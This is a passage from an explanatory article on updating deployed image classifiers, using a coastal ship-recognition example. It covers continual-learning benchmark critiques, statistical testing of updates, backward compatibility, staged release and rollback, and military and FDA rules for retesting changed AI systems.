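| Grassi's memory, unlimited | 0.887 | 0.954 |
| Random sample of 1,000 items | 0.807 | 0.897 |
| Latest 5,000 items | 0.922 | 0.552 |
| Latest 100 items | 0.988 | 0.014 |
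| kNN-LM (frozen head plus growing memory) | 0.823 | 0.963 |
| Linear head, one step per correction | 0.544 | 0.928 |
| A-GEM | 0.484 | 0.938 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.405 | 0.946 |
| LoRA | 0.771 | 0.108 |
| Frozen linear head, no updates | 0.000 | 0.952 |

The memory that kept only the latest 100 items had the best novel-class accuracy and almost the worst retained accuracy. The stream of corrections contained only the ten new classes, so they gradually displaced everything else from the memory. The system then had to choose among only about ten classes instead of 77, which made the new questions easy and the old ones nearly impossible. Elastic weight consolidation, by contrast, protected the old classes but learned to recognise fewer than half of the new questions.

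At these rates, and with the coastal authority's proportions of 990 ships of old types to ten of the new one, the frozen head would name 942 ships correctly with no update. Elastic weight consolidation would do slightly worse, naming 941, while the 100-item memory would name 24 and Grassi's unlimited memory 953.

The results need independent confirmation. Grassi is an independent researcher who tested his own system, apparently without peer review, and the paper's citations are still placeholders. His system's accuracy on new classes is 0.887 in the main table and 0.905 in another, though this difference is smaller than the variation between runs. More seriously, his own figures contradict the paper's main claim that only his system exceeds 80% on new classes and 90% on old ones in every setting. When it received one in ten corrections, it reached only 0.655 on Banking77's new classes. On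 the other dataset, CLINC150, it reached 0.637 on new classes and 0.807 on old ones. In the main setting, kNN-LM also passes both thresholds.

The comparison with LoRA is particularly weak. Grassi says the LoRA model's encoder, DeBERTa-v3-large, has 1.5 billion parameters, but he also describes 24 blocks, and the size of the adapters implies a width of 1,024. 24 blocks of that width contain about 0.3 billion parameters, not counting the word embeddings. More importantly, the LoRA model's accuracy on the old kinds was only 67.5% before the corrections began, compared with about 95% for the frozen head. The LoRA model was then trained for a single step on each correction, without replay.

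Grassi acknowledges that replay or larger batches might improve retention. Results on images suggest that replay could make a large difference. When Li and colleagues tested *STABLE*, they also ran LoRA with a standard training method through 100 updates. Its final accuracy was 0.7% without replay and 62.9% with 2,000 stored images.

The encoder behind most of the systems, bge-large-en-v1.5, may also have been trained on the test sets. Both datasets were public by 2020, and Grassi doesn't report checking for this. If the encoder had already learned to separate the ten "new" kinds, adding them to a memory would be easier than adding truly new ones. Repeating the test with questions written after the encoder's release would help settle this.

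The broad result agrees with Geirhos and colleagues' finding for images that a memory can learn new classes with little harm to old ones if the encoder separates the classes. The benchmark can't show how a system handles analysts who disagree, because every correction is right. It also doesn't test pictures from the same flight or camera.

### Remedies and their costs

Balanced sampling draws equal numbers of training examples from each class, so the newest label doesn't dominate. Balancing flights as well keeps one flight with 500 frames from outweighing ten flights with five each. Like replay, balanced sampling requires stored examples of the old classes. With ten pictures per class in each batch, each of the authority's 20 service vessels would appear in every second batch, and the model might memorise them.

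Holding out whole flights can reveal whether the model has learned the background. If engineers choose test pictures at random from the 200, nearly every one has close relatives in the training set, and a model that recognises the water will still pass. Leaving out all 50 pictures from one flight makes the test harder if that flight had a different background. But this removes a quarter of the training data, and the 50 test pictures are equivalent to only about two independent ones. Engineers can train four times, leaving out a different flight each time, but this takes about four times the computing, and the combined test is still equivalent to only eight independent pictures.

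Smaller or less frequent updates limit the influence of any one correction but slow adaptation. In *Learning from One Continuous Video Stream*, updating every 16 frames, or 0.64 seconds, was a reasonable compromise. A setting that works well for one task may work poorly for another. Li and colleagues tried a fixed penalty for moving away from the previous weights and chose the strength that worked best on part of ImageNet-A, where accuracy was 56.4%. The same strength gave only 38.8% on ImageNet-R. *STABLE*, which strengthens the penalty when the weights move too far and relaxes it afterwards, reached 62.3% and 73.1%, respectively.

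With delayed acceptance, a correction affects the model only after a second analyst agrees or similar corrections arrive from another flight. This protects the model from isolated mistakes and unusual backgrounds, but it slows updates. A compromise is to store the correction immediately in a memory, where engineers can easily delete it, and retrain the encoder on it only after confirmation.

Expiry dates remove corrections that may no longer apply, such as those for a temporary camera setting. Applying them to every correction can greatly reduce retained accuracy. In Grassi's test, retained accuracy was 0.552 with a memory of the latest 5,000 items and 0.943 with a random sample of the same size. Expiry dates can also leave too few examples of rare classes. If the authority relied on its random checks, a 30-day limit would leave it with only about 15 examples of service vessels. The authority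 should therefore set expiry dates only for corrections with a temporary cause, and archive those that may be useful again, such as corrections for long winter shadows.

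## Testing and releasing an update quickly

None of these remedies guarantees a good update, so engineers have to test each new version before it replaces the working one. The coastal authority needs to know the novel-class accuracy on pictures of service vessels taken on days and flights that weren't used for training. It also needs to know the retained accuracy for each of the five old types, broken down by conditions such as summer and winter.

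Engineers also need to recheck calibration, because a threshold chosen for the old model's probabilities may not suit the new model's. Suppose the new model gives 100 test images a top probability of about 0.90. If it is calibrated, it will usually be right on 84 to 96 of them. With 86 right, the shortfall from 90 could be chance, but if only 75 are right, engineers should refit the temperature and check again on other images.

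The last check is for false alarms. The novelty detector in the earlier example flagged 5% of known ships, or about 50 a day. If an update raises that to 7%, the analyst gets about 20 more false alarms every day, even if the classifier's accuracy hasn't changed.

### How many images a test needs

Suppose the old model is 90% accurate and the engineers want to notice if the new one is only 87% accurate. If they test each version on its own random sample, the number of labelled images per version is

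n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so two equally good versions will seem to differ in one test out of 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test will detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. Here n is about 1,770. The two samples together would take an analyst who checks 50 ships a day about 71 days.

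Testing both versions on the same images is much quicker, because neither version can get an easier sample. Let b be the share of images that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong, and c the share that change the other way. Then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)².

If 4% of answers become wrong and 1% become right, accuracy again falls by three points, but the test needs only about 430 images, or nine days of checks. The saving shrinks as more answers change. If 10% become wrong and 7% become right, accuracy falls by the same amount, but the test needs almost 1,500 images.

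The authority can go even faster by again labelling only the ships on which the two versions disagree. In a sample of 430 ships, which takes less than half a day to collect, that is about 22 ships, plus any that both versions get wrong in different ways. These labels show the difference in accuracy between the versions, but not how accurate either one is. The software should hide which version gave which answer, so that the analyst doesn't favour one. Spreading the sample over several days is also better, because ships from one morning share the same light and weather.

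A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that an update is safe. Suppose that, of the 430 ships, the update misclassifies ten that the old classifier got right and corrects six that it got wrong. The estimated loss is 0.9 points, but the plausible range runs from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 0.9. Losing one point on the old types would cancel the gain from the new class, so the authority should decide in advance how large a loss it will accept. It should release the update only if the whole range is better than that limit. If an update changes 5% of answers, half of them for the better, ruling out a one-point loss with 80% power takes about 3,900 ships, which means four days of traffic and roughly 200 disagreements to label.

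Testing each class and condition separately takes much more work. Five ship types, two seasons and two cameras make 20 groups. If the engineers test each group at the 5% level, they have a 64% chance of at least one false warning when nothing has changed. The Bonferroni correction keeps that chance to at most 5%, but each group then needs about 815 images instead of 430. The authority also has to keep an archive of labelled images so that the engineers can test conditions that are out of season.

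### Rare classes and worn-out test sets

Service vessels take much longer to test. The first update needs only a rough figure, because the old model gets all of them wrong. If the new model names 16 out of 20 fresh examples correctly, its true accuracy is probably between 58% and 92%. Even 20 out of 20 would leave room for an error rate of 14%, because a model with that rate has a 5% chance of making no mistakes:

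(1 − 0.14)²⁰ ≈ 0.05.

To rule out an error rate above 5% in the same way, the model would have to name 59 service vessels without a mistake.

Later updates are harder to test because they could damage what the model has learned about service vessels. Detecting a fall from 90% to 87% on this class alone would take 430 service vessels, under the same assumptions as before. At ten a day, collecting them would take 43 days if analysts identify every one, and well over two years if they rely on random checks. More computing power wouldn't shorten either wait. Searching with the classifier's own embeddings would find examples faster but, like the novelty detector, would favour easy examples. The ships' radio signals are a better source where they are available, since they don't depend on how a vessel looks.

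A test set also becomes less reliable as engineers reuse it. Suppose they try 20 versions on the same 400 images, and every version is really 90% accurate. Chance moves each measured accuracy by about 1.5 points, so the best of the 20 will typically score about 92.8% if their errors are independent. Versions of one model make many of the same errors, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. The test becomes unreliable faster if engineers study the model's mistakes on it and collect similar pictures for training.

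Fresh images don't fully solve this problem, because a worse version can still pass by chance. A version that is three points worse has a one-in-five chance of passing the test described above. If the engineers submit five equally bad versions, each tested on a new sample, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The authority could keep a locked test set for final decisions, limit the number of attempts, and regularly replace the images with new ones from its random checks.

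### When a better model makes new mistakes

An update can raise accuracy and still introduce errors in answers that people had come to rely on. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, use the term "negative flip" for an image that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. If an update corrects the names of 5% of the authority's ships and makes another 2% wrong, accuracy rises from 90% to 93%. But the new model misnames about 20 ships a day that the old model would have named correctly.

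Negative flips can do more harm than you would expect from their number. Suppose that, out of 100 ships, the old model is right on all 70 large ones but only 10 of the 30 small boats, so it is 80% accurate. The analyst knows this and checks every small boat but none of the large ships, so the final record has no errors. A new model is right on 64 large ships and 24 small boats, so it is 88% accurate. If the analyst still checks only the small boats, the record now contains six errors.

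Bansal and colleagues (2019) tested this effect on people in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. Workers labelled objects with advice from an AI called Marvin, which was initially right 80% of the time. They could accept its recommendation or press "compute", which represented doing the task themselves, perfectly but at a cost. The researchers then updated Marvin. Updates that kept the old pattern of errors improved the team's performance. Updates that introduced errors where Marvin had been reliable made the team perform worse, even though Marvin had become more accurate overall.

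The experiment simplifies real work, since an analyst who checks a ship can still be wrong. But incompatible updates can also arise from ordinary retraining. In simulations of three high-stakes tasks, Bansal and colleagues found that training on more data improved the classifier but sometimes left compatibility low.

Their compatibility score is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right:

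compatibility = number both get right / number the old model gets right.

For the update that took accuracy from 90% to 93%, the compatibility score is 88/90, or about 0.98. Adding a term to the training loss that penalises only new mistakes can raise the score. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), a follow-up that looks for a better balance between compatibility and accuracy, explains that a heavier penalty usually gives fewer new mistakes but also pulls the new model towards the old one's predictions and lowers its accuracy.

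Yan and colleagues propose focal distillation, which also trains the new model to agree with the old one but gives more weight to images that the old one classified correctly. One way to write such a loss is

L = L_labels + λ × average of w(x) × d(x),

where d(x) is the difference between the two models' outputs for image x, and w(x) is larger if the old model was right. The weighting suits the authority, because ordinary distillation would also copy the old model's wrong names for service vessels. They also found fewer negative flips, with no loss of accuracy, when the reference model was an ensemble of several networks. An operator whose model in service is a single network would have to replace it with an ensemble first to get that benefit.

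Some flips matter much more than others, so fewer flips are not always better. After an oil spill, one tanker that the new model mislabels as a cargo ship could matter more than several errors on ferries and tugs. Analysts could review the flips before the release, which takes little time when there are only a few dozen, and tell their colleagues where the new model needs more checking.

### Releasing a version and taking it back

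A test on stored images can't reveal every problem, so operators often introduce a new version in stages and prepare to withdraw it.

| Measure | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Crashes, slow processing, unexpected image formats, a jump in alarms | How analysts respond to the new answers |
| Staged release | Extra workload, misplaced trust, problems in daily use | Problems at other sites and in other seasons |
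| Version records | Which model, data or setting lies behind an error | Errors that nobody notices |
| Rollback | Nothing by itself, but it shortens the life of a known fault | Wrong answers that users have already acted on |

In shadow running, the new version processes live images while users see only the old version's answers. The authority can collect cases where the two versions disagree without risking the daily record. A few days are enough to test the common vessel types, but only a few dozen service vessels appear in that time.

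In a staged release, only some users get the new version at first. If it handles a tenth of the traffic and loses five percentage points of accuracy on the old types, it causes about five extra errors a day instead of 50. After four days, the authority has 20 wrong names to correct instead of 200. However, a trial only at the wind farm would not reveal that the model had learned to recognise turbines instead of ships.

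A useful version record lists the weights, the class definitions, the training pictures and corrections, the thresholds, the test results and the person who approved the release. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect in September 2026 and similarly requires software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. The instruction covers AI as a programming tool, not classifiers in the field, but both need records that let people trace an error to its source.

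Rollback works only if the operator has kept everything the old version needs. If the update changed the encoder, the operator has to restore the old prototypes and stored embeddings along with the old weights. Rolling back would also remove the authority's service-vessel class, and the old model may not suit a camera installed since. It helps to decide in advance what will trigger a rollback, such as a given number of false alarms in a day, because people who have worked on an update may be slow to give up on it.

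### Retesting under Directive 3000.09

The US military has written rules for retesting changed weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what an operator has selected. It doesn't apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapons, so it wouldn't cover the coastal classifier. It probably wouldn't cover Project AMMO's mine-hunting drones either, if they carry no weapons.

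After a weapon passes its first operational test, the directive requires further testing of any change, as the Pentagon's testing director instructs, mainly to make sure that critical safety features haven't degraded. The tests must also identify any new operating states (conditions the system can be in), and the director can order extra tests of each one. If the way the system moves between states changes, the whole system may need another operational test.

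The directive also treats speed as a safety feature. Tests must confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the system's algorithms on new data. Before certain autonomous weapons enter service, senior officials must verify that engineers could correct unintended behaviour in time. The military services must also watch for changes in a system's design or surroundings that call for more tests. But the directive sets no sample sizes or limits on lost accuracy, so a classifier that got worse at one class could pass if the testers didn't consider that class critical to safety.

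Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. They need a new review if their algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so substantially that the old approval no longer covers them. Adding a new type of target could therefore trigger a review, while improving recognition of an approved target in snow might not. The rules don't define "substantially". Semi-autonomous weapons and several defensive systems are exempt from this review but must still follow the testing rules.

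The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in urgent cases. The waiver clause covers the review and its approvals but doesn't mention the separate section on testing, so a waiver should not remove the duty to retest. Little is publicly known about how the review works in practice. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that no weapon had been required to go through it as of 2019, and that it was unclear whether any had since.

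The rules may also have changed. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. The deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version.

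Congress may add its own requirements through a draft defence bill that has not been enacted. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate committee's draft would write the review process into law, specify testing criteria, and create a central record of failures and near misses. The testing director's office would have to check that the systems work in realistic conditions, yet the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

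Written rules also work only if people follow them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that officials from three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. Without monitoring, nobody would know when a fielded model needs an update or when an update has made things worse. The survey concerned a 2021 memo on responsible AI, not Directive 3000.09. It covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

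### Approving kinds of change in advance

Another way to combine speed with review is to approve changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a medical device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes it covers without a new application for each one (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI Enabled Device*, 2024).

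A predetermined change control plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The FDA published its first final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024. It issued a later version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025 and still listed that version as final in February 2026. According to Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the guidance also covers labelling and quality-system duties and explains when a change still needs a new submission.

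A similar plan for the coastal authority might allow engineers to add a ship type by fitting a new prototype, as long as the encoder stays the same. It could require 59 fresh examples classified without an error, no more than one point of lost accuracy on the old types, and four days of shadow running. Nobody could relax these limits after a disappointing result. The plan wouldn't have to name the service vessel, because approval would cover any type added this way.

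Under Directive 3000.09, officials have to decide after a weapon is changed whether it still fits its earlier approval. A change control plan settles more of this beforehand, but only for changes that someone foresaw. The authority's plan would not help if a sensor failed and the only remedy was to retrain the encoder for a different camera. A plan worded broadly enough to cover every emergency would hardly restrict anyone.

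### Field updates or central approval

People in the field see new objects first. Each day an update is delayed, the coastal authority gets ten more wrong names, and a unit under attack by drones could lose lives. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 order from the US defence secretary to speed up approvals for counter-drone systems. Commanders are to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use, and approvers are to give interim or time-limited permission when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. The order also bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk.

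The usual reply is that a field team has too little data to know whether its update is safe. Its recent pictures come from one place, and the people who made the update also want it to work. The counter-drone order still leaves someone to decide whether retraining is a material change, since retraining can change every weight in a network while the product keeps its name.

Central approval allows an update to be tested on larger test sets from many sites, by people who didn't build it. A central office can also look for deliberately false corrections and track which version runs where. For suppliers, the presidential memorandum moves toward central approval by directing agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

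But a central office may have no pictures of the thing that prompted the update. If its archive predates the wind farm, it can measure accuracy on the old classes very well, but it can't measure accuracy on the new class until pictures arrive from the field. Project AMMO's update cycle used to take six months, when its data traveled by hard drive. Reviewers may also be too cautious if people blame them for bad updates but not for slow ones.

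How much testing can wait depends on whether people can undo the errors. Suppose a quick update would name all ten daily service vessels correctly but has a one in five chance of losing five points of accuracy on the old types, or about 50 ships a day. The expected loss is about 0.2 × 50, or ten ships a day, which cancels the gain. If the authority can spot such a loss and roll back within a day, a bad update causes about 50 wrong names once, while a good one prevents ten every day. The quick update is then worth the risk, because analysts can correct a wrong name in a shipping record. The same arithmetic doesn't justify a quick update to a weapon, because nobody can reverse a strike on the wrong ship.

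The authority could divide the work by what an update changes. Its own analysts could add a prototype at one site, within limits agreed in advance and with the old version ready to be restored. Retraining the encoder affects every class at every site, so that work would go to the central engineers, along with the field team's labelled pictures of service vessels.
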